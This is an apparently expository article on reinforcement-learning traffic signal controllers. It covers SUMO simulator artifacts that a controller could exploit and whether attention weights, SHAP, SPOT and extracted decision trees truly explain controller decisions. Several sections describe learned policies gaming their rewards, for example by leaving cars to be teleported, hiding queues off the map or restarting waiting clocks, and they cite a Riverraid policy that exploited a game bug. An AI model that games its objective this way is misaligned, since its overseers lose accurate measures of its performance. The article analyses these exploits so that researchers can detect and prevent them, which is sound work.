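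In SUMO, cars therefore leave a lane even if its signal stays red. The first car disappears after five minutes, the next one moves up, and its own five-minute count begins. Each lane loses at most 12 cars an hour this way. On a real street, those drivers would stay where they are, turn round or run the red.

A controller whose reward counts everybody's delay does worse by leaving a side-road car until SUMO teleports it than by serving it. Suppose the main road carries 900 cars an hour, its saturation flow is 1,800 cars an hour, and one car is waiting on the side road. Serving that car means stopping the main road for about 15 seconds. Nearly 4 cars arrive in that time, and their queue takes another 15 seconds to clear, so main-road drivers lose about 56 seconds in total. Leaving the side-road car for SUMO to teleport adds 300 seconds of delay. The delay would be longer on a street, where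 cars aren't teleported.

A controller can gain much more from gridlock. Suppose four full roads form a loop around a block, and the first car on each is waiting for space on the next. On real streets, nobody can move, and in Bangkok the police have to untangle such jams by hand. In SUMO, a car at the front is removed from the loop after five minutes, which leaves a gap. A controller that sends traffic into full roads is therefore penalized for a limited jam, while the same decision in a city could cause an open-ended one.

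SUMO's developers treat teleports as a sign that something is wrong with a simulation. In the sumo-user mailing list thread *Teleporting Vehicle* (2021), developer Jakob Erdmann wrote that he knew of no studies on how many teleports are acceptable, but that the team's rule of thumb for large simulations was to tolerate them below 0.1% of total traffic. In a network with 1,200 cars, one lane on permanent red would produce about ten times that limit. Erdmann gave unsuitable signal plans as one possible cause of deadlock at roundabouts.

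Erdmann advised in *Grid Deadlock* (2018), on the sumo-user mailing list, that the teleporting limit should not be shorter than the longest signal cycle, since drivers can expect to wait that long. The default of 300 seconds serves this purpose. The user he was answering had tried limits of 1 and 10 seconds and found that SUMO teleported everything. A negative value turns off teleporting for gridlock, which lets researchers check whether a controller depends on teleporting.

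Switching it off can leave a congested network at a standstill, so some researchers change the simulation in other ways. *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings* (2020) modified SUMO's default routing so that a grid of 81 intersections could fill up without gridlock. Horsuwan and Aswakul ran their Bangkok network with a setting that keeps cars from entering a junction when their exit road is full. A simulated controller that gives green to traffic heading for a full road wastes that green, but the next phase still works normally. On the real roads, cars get trapped in the intersection and block the crossing traffic, so changing the phase no longer helps.

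### Queues beyond the edge of the map

A simulator can place a new car on a road only if there is room for it. If there isn't, the car waits outside the network, and a count of vehicles on the road doesn't include it. Zheng and colleagues used roads 300 metres long for their single-intersection tests. At 7.5 metres per car, one lane of such a road holds 40 cars. If the side road in the invented example were that long and had one lane, 260 of its 300 cars would still be waiting outside the network at the end of the hour.

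Some rewards leave these cars out by definition. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) counts each vehicle's waiting time from the moment it enters an incoming road, so a car that has not yet entered adds nothing. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), which uses SUMO to test a general method for evaluating policies, sets the reward to minus the current number of vehicles. If that number covers only cars on the road, this reward also omits cars that have not entered.

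Under such a count, a controller earns little reward for serving its worst queue. If 10 cars leave a full road and 10 more enter from outside, the count stays the same, whereas it falls by 10 if the cars leave a road with no hidden queue. The controller can therefore improve its reward by moving green time away from the overloaded road. On a real street, the queue on that road would extend back through the upstream intersection and block traffic there too.

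The gap matters much less when the roads have spare capacity. Suppose the reward in the invented example subtracts the number of cars on the road every second. Ordinary control then scores −81,000 over the hour, which is the negative of the sum of all travel times. The permanent red scores about −170,400, because the 40 visible cars on the side road are subtracted every second after the road fills up. The controller would therefore still learn to serve the side road under this reward, even though the permanent red would score best on an average over finished trips.

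### Waiting clocks that restart

SUMO's counter for stuck vehicles resets to zero when a car creeps forward, so a reward that measures waiting the same way can miss long delays. *Joint Optimization of Traffic Signal Control and Vehicle Routing* (2023) combines the total waiting time in each control step with the time the first vehicle in the queue has waited "since it stops". This extra term penalizes the controller for leaving the front driver standing for a long time.

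Suppose ten cars have stood at a red light for 60 seconds. A very short green lets two of them through. The third moves to the front and stops again, so its recorded waiting time restarts from zero, although its driver has already waited more than a minute. A controller can repeat this to keep the extra term small without clearing the queue. On a street, drivers would creep forward and stop several times before getting through, and each short green would add lost time. The rest of the reward limits this exploit because it still penalizes every car that is stopped during a step.

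The reward causes this problem, although it may do so through a counter that the simulator supplies. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* measures all the time a car has waited since it entered the road, which prevents the problem on that road.

### Episodes with a fixed end

Unlike real traffic, a training episode ends. Alemzadeh and colleagues used episodes of 400 seconds. Their algorithm sets the value of the last action to its immediate reward alone, so a queue left on the road at the end brings no later penalty.

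The end of an episode distorts the estimated value of decisions that cause delay before they bring benefits. A phase change 10 seconds before the end spends 5 of those seconds on yellow and all-red, and most of the cars it would help get through after the episode is over. The learning algorithm therefore counts the lost time but misses most of the benefit. Because the controller doesn't observe the time, its bad behaviour isn't confined to the end, and the distorted estimates also influence its choices in similar situations earlier on. Longer episodes reduce the problem, since the last minute makes up 15% of a 400-second episode but less than 2% of an hour-long one.

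A fixed end can do more harm when the reward measures change. In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, each reward is the accumulated waiting time *W* before an action minus the accumulated waiting time after it. If one simply adds up the rewards of an episode with *T* steps, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(W_t - W_{t+1}) = W_0 - W_T$$

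With a discount factor of 1, all policies that leave the same accumulated waiting time at the end would earn the same total reward. If the roads start empty and every car has left by the last second, that total is zero however long the cars waited. A discount factor below 1 largely fixes this, because reducing the waiting time early then counts for more than reducing it late. With this reward, the discount factor therefore partly determines what the controller is trained to do.

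### Phase changes that cost too little

Simulated signals can change from green to red instantly, so designers have to add clearance intervals themselves. Zheng and colleagues used 5 seconds, which is customary in the field. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* used 3 time steps of yellow to keep cars from making emergency stops. Some studies are more careful. For example, *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a real corridor in Vissim and took its minimum greens, yellow times and clearance times from the signal plans in use there.

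If these intervals are too short, or simulated drivers start the instant the light turns green, frequent switching looks efficient. In the earlier example of two conflicting movements that take turns every 10 seconds, a simulation that loses only 3 seconds of yellow per change can serve 1,260 vehicles an hour across both movements. At the 70-foot intersection from the FHWA formulas, yellow and red clearance take 5.2 seconds, and slow starts might take another 2. That leaves 2.8 seconds in every 10, enough for about 500 vehicles an hour. If demand were higher than that, queues that stay short in the simulator would keep growing on the street.

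In the experiments by Schumacher and colleagues, the controller could change phase every 5 seconds, with 2 seconds of yellow. A controller that switched at every opportunity would have 3 seconds of green each time in the simulation. On the street, at the 70-foot intersection, it would have no green, because the clearance intervals alone would take longer than the 5 seconds between decisions.

Alemzadeh and colleagues used a minimum green of 10 seconds, 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red, and reported that performance was highly sensitive to these values. They also subtracted a fixed penalty for every phase change. With their weights, one change is penalized as much as 50 seconds of waiting by a single car. Such a penalty can discourage rapid switching even when the simulated lost time is too small. Infrequent switching is then little evidence that the controller has learned how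 much a phase change delays traffic, because it results from a penalty the designers chose.

### Detectors and road users without faults

Kwesiga and colleagues' controller reads the traffic state directly from SUMO through TraCI, an interface that lets other programs query and control the simulation, so its vehicle counts are exact. Schumacher and colleagues supplied more detailed data, with positions and speeds for every 8-metre segment of road. With such data, a controller can end a green the moment the last car has crossed. A real detector sometimes misses a car or reports one that isn't there, so the same policy might end the green before a driver has crossed or, worse, never give a green to a driver it can't detect.

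The Bangkok study tried to avoid this by placing simulated detectors where real ones existed, but two differences remained. Each real camera has a limited field of view, whereas the simulated zones join up and report exact occupancy. Horsuwan and Aswakul also added 50-metre detectors on the exit roads, which the real intersection didn't have, because they considered them necessary for learning about gridlock. They openly presented this as an argument for buying the detectors. Without them, the controller would lack the information it needs to recognise a full exit road.

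Exact information isn't always a flaw in the simulated physics, because a city could install better sensors and the policy might then work as intended. It becomes a problem mainly when researchers compare a learned controller that observes every car with an actuated one that detects cars with a few wire loops. Part of the learned controller's lead may then come from its detectors.

Simulated road users can also be too well behaved. According to a reply in the sumo-user mailing list's *Issue of Vehicles Stopping at Intersections* (2024), SUMO's vehicles try to avoid collisions at intersections and may stay stopped on green while others are still crossing. An all-red time that is too short therefore causes a small delay in the simulator, when it could cause a crash on a street. If two simulated vehicles do collide, SUMO by default immediately moves the rear one to the next section of its route,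 so the collision doesn't block the road as a real one would.

Long waits are also safe in a simulator where people always obey the signal. Real drivers may decide that a signal is broken, and pedestrians may cross on red. A controller that makes people wait for several minutes in such a simulator is penalized for the delay but not for the danger.

These behaviours can also hurt a controller's score. That mailing-list reply was to a user of the test environment that Ault and Sharon introduced. When learned controllers ran the signals, buses stood still on green even though the roads ahead had space, and the queues kept growing. The suggested cause was collision avoidance. The person who replied mentioned a setting that disables it but warned that this makes the simulation less realistic.

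### Documented and plausible cases

There is little published evidence that signal controllers exploit these flaws. The braking reward is one documented case of reward misspecification in signal control, and the Flow on-ramp is another in a neighbouring field. There are no known demonstrations of a signal controller exploiting a simulator artifact. Teleporting, cars outside the map, restarting clocks, phase changes with little penalty, perfect detectors, obedient road users and fixed episode ends remain plausible explanations for a good score. The documentation and published reward formulas show that several of these flaws exist, but not that a trained controller has gained from one.

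Learned policies can exploit simulator bugs. In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, the policy flew a plane in the video game Riverraid and was rewarded for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game carried on, which earned a high reward for doing nothing. In a traffic simulator, however, teleporting usually doesn't increase a reward that counts everyone's delay, so the better places to look for an exploit are gridlocked networks and rewards that fail to count waiting cars.

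## Do attention weights and feature attributions show what the controller has learned?

A controller that exploits its simulator and one that manages queues well may respond to different inputs, so researchers try to find out which inputs drive each decision. Some use attention weights, which are numbers that certain networks compute while making a decision. Others use feature attribution, a separate calculation that scores the importance of a trained network's inputs. Either method can produce a picture of the intersection that highlights the lanes with the highest scores. Those lanes may have had little effect on the choice of phase, so a highlight on the lane with the longest queue doesn't show that the controller responded to that queue.

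### From lanes to phases

Researchers first used attention in signal control to handle intersections of different shapes. An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a network trained at a four-armed intersection can't control a three-armed one. *AttendLight* (Oroojlooy, Hajinezhad and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using attention to condense any number of lanes into a fixed-size summary.

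Each lane starts as four numbers: the moving vehicles in each of three 100-metre segments before the intersection, and the vehicles waiting. A first layer turns these into a longer list of numbers, the lane's vector *r*. The average vector of all lanes in a phase, called the query *q*, serves as a standard of comparison. The network then computes a score for each lane *i*:

$$a_i = u_a \tanh(U_r \bar{r}_i + U_q \bar{q})$$

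The bars stand for a further learned transformation, and *u*, *U*ᵣ and *U*_q are also learned in training. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weighted sum of the lane vectors represents the phase:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

In an invented phase with three lanes, each vector is a single number, the queue divided by 10, and the score is 2 tanh(*r* − *q*). The average *q* is 0.6.

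| Lane | Cars waiting | *r* | *r* − *q* | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 0.686 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.234 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.07 | 0.080 |

The phase's number *z* is 0.686 × 1.2 + 0.234 × 0.6 + 0.080 × 0, or about 0.96. A competing phase has 5 cars in each of its three lanes, so its lanes get equal weights and its number is 0.5.

A second attention step compares the phases. Its query comes from a memory of which phases recently had green. If this step scores each phase at twice its number, softmax gives the phase with lanes A, B and C a weight of 72% and the other phase 28%. In AttendLight, each phase's weight is the probability that the controller chooses it. Because these weights are the policy's output, they describe the policy accurately but don't explain it, so any explanation has to come from the lane weights.

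### What a lane weight leaves out

The attention weights within a phase sum to one, so they show each lane's relative weight but not the total amount of traffic. Three equally full lanes get a third each, whether each holds 2 cars or 20. For this reason, *BEVLight* (2026), a controller that works from drone images, adds a separate traffic total to each phase.

AttendLight's published formulas take a weighted average over a phase's lanes and include no total, which affects its decisions as well as its explanations. A weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so three lanes with 12 waiting cars each give a phase the same representation as a single lane with 12. If the exit roads are empty, max-pressure control would give the three-lane phase three times the pressure of the single-lane phase.

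An attention weight also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the cars in a lane counted for or against giving a phase the green light. Oroojlooy and colleagues include exit lanes among a phase's lanes. Cars on a full exit road are a reason to hold traffic back, but the network could give that lane a high weight either for that reason or because it mistook the cars for waiting demand. The mistake is conceivable because none of the four numbers describing a lane indicates whether it is an entry or an exit.

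### Claims that the weights make sense

Controllers that use attention work well in simulation. Oroojlooy and colleagues tested AttendLight in CityFlow on 112 combinations of intersection layout, phases and traffic. When they trained a separate network for each combination, average travel time improved by 46% over fixed-time control and by 39% over max-pressure control. They also trained one network on 42 of the combinations and ran it on the other 70, where travel times were on average 13% longer than with separately trained networks. Attention therefore helps a controller handle unfamiliar layouts, but this doesn't mean that the attention weights correctly explain its decisions.

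Other designs use attention to relate phases or neighbouring roads. AttentionLight, by Zhang, Xie and Deng, uses it to capture correlations between phases. *Bayesian Critique-Tune-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Pressure for Multi-Intersection Traffic Signal Control* (2024) applies it to the lanes upstream and downstream of an intersection and states that "a higher attention weight signifies a stronger impact". This is an assumption about the network that an experiment could disprove.

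The most ambitious claim comes from several of the researchers who compared a PPO controller with optimised actuated control. Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, treat each lane and the timing of the phases as separate entities, each with its own vector. One stage of attention relates the two kinds of entity to each other, and another relates entities of the same kind. Attention of this type usually scores a phase *p* against a lane *l* by multiplying their vectors:

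$$w_{pl} = \frac{e^{q_p \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m} e^{q_p \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *q* comes from the phase, *k* comes from the lane, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The sum runs over all lanes *m*. Kwesiga and colleagues call a grid of such weights an affinity matrix, which an engineer could watch while the signal runs.

According to the abstract, the controller produced less delay than leading alternatives in a microscopic simulation, and its weights "align precisely with established traffic engineering principles". The abstract doesn't name the principles, describe the intersection or mention any test that changed a highlighted input. The claim of alignment is hard to assess without knowing what pattern of weights would have counted against it.

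Kwesiga and colleagues also describe the matrix as measuring the direct influence of phases on traffic volumes and queues. The network computes its attention weights before the green begins, so they can't measure the green's effect on a queue, although training may have shaped them to anticipate it. The design also computes several sets of weights in parallel, and one attention stage works on vectors that the other has already blended. A single matrix can therefore show only part of how a lane's data affect the decision.

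A controller that exploits its simulator might also have sensible-looking weights. The hypothetical controller that held the side road on red for a whole hour looked excellent on an average over finished trips. High weights on the busy main road would fit that controller's behavior just as well as they fit the textbook idea that heavy traffic needs more green.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

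Researchers in language processing argued about the same inference several years earlier. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and answer questions. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained networks and searched for very different ones, and they often found some that gave nearly the same output. If many sets of weights lead to the same answer, a picture of one set can't explain that answer.

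The invented intersection has this property too. Replacing the weights of lanes A, B and C with a third each lowers the phase's number from 0.96 to 0.6. That is still above 0.5, so the phase remains the more probable one, although its probability falls from 72% to 55%. A controller that always takes the most probable phase would make the same choice.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that the test was unfair. The rest of the network had learned to work with its original attention weights, so replacing them after training disrupts it. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. For a fairer test, they trained complete networks to use different attention weights. They also trained networks with fixed equal weights, and on some tasks these did about as well as ordinary ones, so attention had contributed little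 there. On other tasks, a simpler model did better with the original weights than with the alternatives, so the original weights carried useful information.

Researchers could easily run a similar comparison for a signal controller by training a second one whose lane weights are always equal. If the second controller manages traffic just as well, the skill comes from other parts of the network and the learned weights explain little of it. If it does worse, attention contributes something, and researchers could then investigate what.

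The reply makes a good case against dismissing attention in general, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a particular weight shows how much a particular lane affected a decision. Testing that claim requires changing the lane's input to the controller and measuring how the decision changes.

### Sharing out the credit with SHAP

Feature attribution doesn't require attention. The usual method, SHAP, is based on an idea from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are how far the network's output departs from its average. The Shapley value of input *i* is

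$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when *i* becomes known as well, and weighting by the fraction averages this change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

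Suppose a controller's average probability of giving the main road green is 50%. Knowing only the main-road queue raises this to 70%, knowing only the side-road queue raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. The main-road queue adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The side-road queue's value is 15 points by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full 40-point rise.

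Twenty-one inputs have about two million subsets, so SHAP limits the calculation to a sample of them, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. To explain a whole policy, researchers usually compute SHAP values for every state in one or more episodes.

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, applied SHAP to a controller for a roundabout with signals both at the entries and on the circulating road. The controller chose among 11 phases and was trained on real traffic data. They first compared its preferred phases with the actual traffic, then used SHAP to estimate how each detector affected its choices. They concluded that traffic volumes and lane occupancy can meaningfully explain those choices. The first comparison is useful because it is based on what the controller did. But SHAP values could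 also match traffic volumes if the controller had learned the usual volumes on each arm and responded only loosely to the queues.

*Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) combined SHAP with deep Q-learning to explain how inputs affect each action. The controller improved travel time by 21%, waiting time by 28% and speed by 21% compared with fixed-time control, but these gains don't show whether the explanations are accurate. A later code release from the same research group, ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, runs on CityFlow, so explanations of controllers trained there describe how they respond to CityFlow's fairly simple traffic.

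Shapley values can change a lot depending on how the calculation treats the inputs it hides. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a direction and a distance from road signs. Either one is enough to identify the car's next turn, so the two get equal credit when the method infers the hidden input from the visible one.

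Queue length and lane occupancy can rise together at a signal. Suppose they always do, and a network uses only the queue, which raises the probability of green from 50% to 90%. If an attribution method infers hidden queue values from occupancy, it credits each feature with 20 percentage points, although the network ignores occupancy. If it fills in hidden inputs independently, as common versions of SHAP do, it credits the queue with all 40. But it then tests the network on impossible traffic, such as a long queue on an empty lane, and training did not determine how the network should respond to that.

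The analyst also has to choose which output to explain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) points out that Shapley values of a predicted score don't measure how an input affects performance, because a controller that lost the input would also act differently, which would change its score too. Shapley values of the predicted score can also be a poor guide to why the controller chose an action. In the Q-learning example with values of −305 for keeping the green and −259.5 for switching, suppose a jam on another road lowers both by 100. SHAP then gives the jam a large Shapley value for each action, but the controller switches with or without it. To explain why it switches, the analyst has to apply SHAP to the difference between the two Q-values.

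### What an analyst sees in MARLens

An explanation of a controller is more useful alongside a record of what its signals did. *MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool that combines the two. It displays each controller's phases over time, its SHAP values, decision trees that imitate its networks, and a replay of the traffic. The example has four intersections in a square, where cars only go straight and each signal has one north-south and one east-west phase. The reward penalises queues and phase changes. Traffic passes through four 400-second stages: east-west only, north-south only, and then two stages with both, where one direction is three times as busy as the other.

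An expert in multi-agent control used the tool to examine episode 17, which had the lowest speed loss of any training episode but not the best reward. The phase display showed that two of the four controllers had kept east-west traffic on green throughout the episode. In the replay, north-south traffic was so congested that cars stood inside the intersections and blocked some east-west traffic too. Most east-west cars still moved freely, which kept the average speed loss low. This made a bad intermediate policy look good, but the controllers weren't exploiting the metric, because it wasn't part of their reward.

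In this episode, the north-south approach was the most important input for one of the two controllers according to its SHAP values, even though that approach never got a green light. The expert thought this was because congestion there lowered the reward so much. Someone who saw only the SHAP values might have concluded that the controller was giving that approach green time to clear its queue.

In a test episode, the same expert found a few cars stuck on an east-west approach after the traffic had switched to north-south only. The decision tree for that intersection's controller used the number of cars on the opposite approach, which was empty, and not the number stuck. This explanation fits the behaviour, which violates the principle that every approach with waiting traffic gets green within a set time. The expert suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a phase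 can last. One test of the explanation would have been to move the stuck cars to the opposite approach and check whether the signal changed.

Another expert's interpretation is more doubtful. She saw that many important inputs came from other intersections and took this as a sign that the controllers monitored each other and cooperated. But in this design only the critic receives data from the whole network, and only during training. Attributions to distant intersections can therefore explain the critic's evaluation but not the actor's choice of phase, which depends on local observations. After training, the actor can respond to another signal only through the cars that reach its own intersection.

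Zhang and colleagues also asked ten traffic-engineering students to rate the tool, and the average for every question was above 5.7 out of 7. These ratings are evidence that the students liked the tool and found it helpful, but they don't measure whether the students drew correct conclusions about the controllers.

### Changing the highlighted input

Changing the traffic in a highlighted lane directly tests whether that lane affects the controller's action. In the invented example, lane A has a weight of 0.69 and lane B has 0.23. Removing four cars from lane A lowers the probability of green from 72% to 57%. Removing four from lane B lowers it by less than one percentage point, because the weights then shift further towards lane A. The weights rank the two lanes correctly but badly understate the difference in their effects.

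In the same test, adding four cars to the empty lane C lowers the phase's number from 0.963 to 0.961, because a short queue pulls the weighted average down. This breaks the rule that more waiting cars should never lower the priority of their own phase. Inspecting the weights would not reveal this fault, because the longest queue would still have the largest weight.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran tests of this kind on networks that play video games. Researchers often explain such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that seem to matter. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and a good player opens a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, and some people concluded that the network had learned to aim for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved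 the tunnel sideways, the highlighting mostly did not move with it, because it had depended on the tunnel's position. In another game, Amidar, they falsified the displayed score in different ways. The network's performance fell more under some changes than others, but the maps stayed similar.

They advised treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by intervening. For signals, location is an obvious thing to test. If the western arm was always busy in training, a controller may favour that arm whether or not it has a queue. Moving the same queue to the eastern arm would show whether the controller is responding to the queue or to the arm. AttendLight would pass this test if the lanes and phases were otherwise alike, because its formulas give the same result whatever order the lanes come in, so a pass would not be evidence of what it had learned.

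The changed traffic has to be physically possible. Removing four cars also changes the occupancy, the number of vehicles in each segment and the waiting times, so removing them in the simulator and recomputing all the inputs is safer than editing one number. If two inputs carry the same information, changing only one may have no effect even though the network uses both, so the test should also change them together. Comparing the phase probabilities as well as the chosen phase helps, because a real response can be too small to change the choice. A minimum green time can also hide a response by blocking a switch.

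A controller can pass all these tests and still be exploiting its simulator. The tests establish which inputs cause an action, but not whether the action raises the controller's reward for a reason that also holds on real streets. Changing the inputs should reveal some exploits. If a controller gives very short greens to restart the waiting clock of the front car, and it receives that clock as an input, changing the clock while keeping the queue the same should change its decisions. This method can't reveal that a controller benefits from cars waiting beyond the edge of the map, because the controller responds only to the queue in its inputs.

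### Looking at consequences

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) addresses part of this gap by examining what happens after each action. Its method, SPOT, builds a tree of possible futures. It draws 100 actions from the policy at the current state and counts how often each occurs. It simulates each distinct action once, then repeats the procedure from each resulting state, to a depth of three decisions. The tree also records the rewards and the critic's estimates. SPOT compares the policy's most likely path with the path that starts from its second choice, and advises a human operator to trust the controller, watch it or intervene.

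With enough draws, the most frequent action is certain to be the policy's most probable one. This guarantee adds little because the network already outputs the probabilities, and the new information comes from the simulated consequences.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT at one four-armed intersection in SUMO, using a controller trained with PPO that took 21 numbers as input and made a decision every 5 seconds. After 600 seconds, they placed a stationary car on the northbound lane, upstream of the detectors, and left it there for another 600 seconds. A queue built up behind it, out of the detectors' range, so the controller's inputs still indicated light traffic on that lane. SHAP explained the controller's decision using these normal-looking inputs, and its explanation showed no sign of a problem. At step 122, SPOT advised the operator to override the controller and switch to another phase,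 although the controller strongly favoured the current one.

Gozlan and Goldman present this as a blind spot of SHAP, but the blind spot was the controller's. SHAP can't assign importance to a car that doesn't appear in the controller's inputs, and doing so would have misdescribed the controller. SPOT's tree uses the same detectors, so the blocked lane also appears to have light traffic at every level of the tree. According to Gozlan and Goldman, the tree detects the later effects of the blockage but not the blockage itself.

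The timing makes it uncertain whether the blockage caused SPOT's warning. The warning came at step 122, only 10 seconds after the blockage began, and the tree covers just the next 15 seconds. At step 172, when the car had blocked the lane for 260 seconds, SPOT recommended trusting the controller. SPOT might have given the same warning at step 122 on a clear road, because the policy may simply have chosen badly. Building the tree from the same state without the stationary car would settle this, and counting warnings over many runs with and without a blockage would show how reliable they are.

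SPOT also had information that a city would lack. It looks ahead by running SUMO, and the simulated road included the stationary car even though the detectors didn't register it. A city would have to start its simulation from detector data. If a car broke down upstream of the detectors, the simulation would omit it, and the tree would predict the effects of each phase as if the road were clear.

For the same reason, SPOT can't expose an exploit of the simulator it runs on. If an artifact of the simulator increased the reward for an action in training, that action will look good in the tree too. One example is the time lost when the signal changes phase. This experiment used 2 seconds of yellow and a decision every 5 seconds, as Schumacher and colleagues did. Those timings are too short for the 70-foot intersection, so a switch that looks good in the tree could be wrong on the street.

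## What do rules extracted from a controller reveal?

Attention weights and SHAP values rank a controller's inputs, but they don't show how the controller uses those inputs to choose a phase. An engineer who knows that waiting time on the side road matters still doesn't know whether a long wait makes a green more or less likely. Some researchers therefore train a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a series of comparisons, such as "more than 5 cars are waiting to turn left", and each result leads either to another comparison or to a phase. Other researchers search directly for a policy that people can read, and use it instead of a network to run the signal.

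### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The obvious way to build a tree is to fit it to a record of the network's decisions. But the tree will make mistakes, and these can lead to traffic that the network never had to handle. If the network kept every queue below 10 cars, the record has no example of how to handle a queue of 25 caused by the tree's mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced a method called VIPER in 2018, which collects examples from the traffic that the tree itself produces. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, describe it as a loop:

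1. Run the current tree as the controller in the simulator and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network controls the signal.
2. Compute which action the network would choose in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by how much the choice of action matters there, and draw a training set in proportion to the weights.
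4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

After the last round, VIPER tests the trees in further simulations and keeps the one with the best score. The weight of a state is

$$p(s) \propto V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *V*(*s*) is the value of the network's own choice and the second term is the value of the worst action. Take two states with two actions each. In the first, the Q-values are −10 and −11, so a wrong choice costs little and the weight is 1. In the second, they are −10 and −60, so the weight is 50. If the data contain 1,000 states like the first and 20 like the second, each group has a total weight of 1,000, and about half of the training set comes from the 20 critical states.

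The weight compares the best action only with the worst, so it can mislead at signals with many phases. Q-values of −10, −10.5 and −60 also give a weight of 50, even though the real choice is between two nearly equal phases and the third may serve an empty road. The Q-values are also estimates of reward in the simulator, so if an artifact raises the reward a lot in some state, that state gets a high weight too. This helps anyone looking for exploits, because training then pushes the tree harder to copy the network's behaviour there.

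### Trees for two German corridors

When several signals are close together, each tree's mistakes also affect the others. HYDRAVIPER, a method from Chen and colleagues, therefore averages the Q-values over a team of signals and compares the team's best combination of phases with its worst, so that all its trees learn from the same critical moments. It also reduces computing time by replacing only the data it discards as unimportant and by using most of its final test runs on the sets of trees that look promising.

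Chen and colleagues tested it in SUMO on models of two real corridors from Ault and Sharon's benchmark. The Cologne corridor has three signals and 4,494 vehicles in a morning peak hour, and the Ingolstadt corridor has seven signals and 3,031 vehicles in an afternoon hour. The trees imitated MPLight, a neural controller designed for large road networks, and could make at most four comparisons per decision. IVIPER and MAVIPER are earlier versions of VIPER for several controllers. The table shows total queue lengths with 95% confidence intervals and the time it took to build the trees.

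| Controller | Queue, Cologne | Hours | Queue, Ingolstadt | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPLight network | 18.9 ± 2.5 | – | 23.0 ± 1.1 | – |
| IVIPER trees | 22.1 ± 2.9 | 9.4 | 21.5 ± 2.1 | 21.1 |
| MAVIPER trees | 25.9 ± 5.2 | 10.4 | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 16.3 |
| HYDRAVIPER trees | 16.7 ± 1.5 | 3.8 | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 3.1 |
| HYDRAVIPER with a tenth of the simulations | 18.8 ± 3.7 | 0.5 | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 1.8 |

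Most of the computation goes into simulation and evaluating combinations of phases. The seven Ingolstadt signals have 1,944 such combinations. Splitting the signals into two teams reduced the number to as few as 72 for the larger team and cut the runtime by up to 47%, with similar queues.

In Ingolstadt the trees clearly outperformed MPLight, the network they imitated. A perfect copy could only have matched it, so the trees must have made different choices that affected performance. One possible reason is that HYDRAVIPER builds trees in 100 rounds and keeps the ones that perform best. The better performance is useful to a city that wants to run the tree itself, but the different choices make the tree a less reliable description of MPLight.

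Chen and colleagues print one Ingolstadt tree, which has ten comparisons. The first checks whether at least two cars are queuing to turn left from the westbound side street. If so, the tree mainly serves the side street. Otherwise, it mainly serves north-south traffic on the main road. Chen and colleagues find this intuitively sensible but acknowledge that only user studies could show whether such trees help people understand a policy.

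A reader can check the tree against the principles of signal timing in a few minutes. All ten comparisons involve the number of cars queuing for some movement, so the tree responds to queues. None involves the exit roads, so it would send cars into a full road as readily as into an empty one. None involves waiting time, so it can't limit how long a driver waits. It also doesn't use the current phase, so it can't require a larger advantage before changing the signal. MPLight may have learned some of these things and the tree, with only four levels of comparisons, may have failed to capture them. We can't tell from the tree alone.

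### How faithful is the tree?

Whether a tree says anything about the network depends on its fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)\right]$$

Here π is the network's policy, π̂ is the tree's, and the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement.

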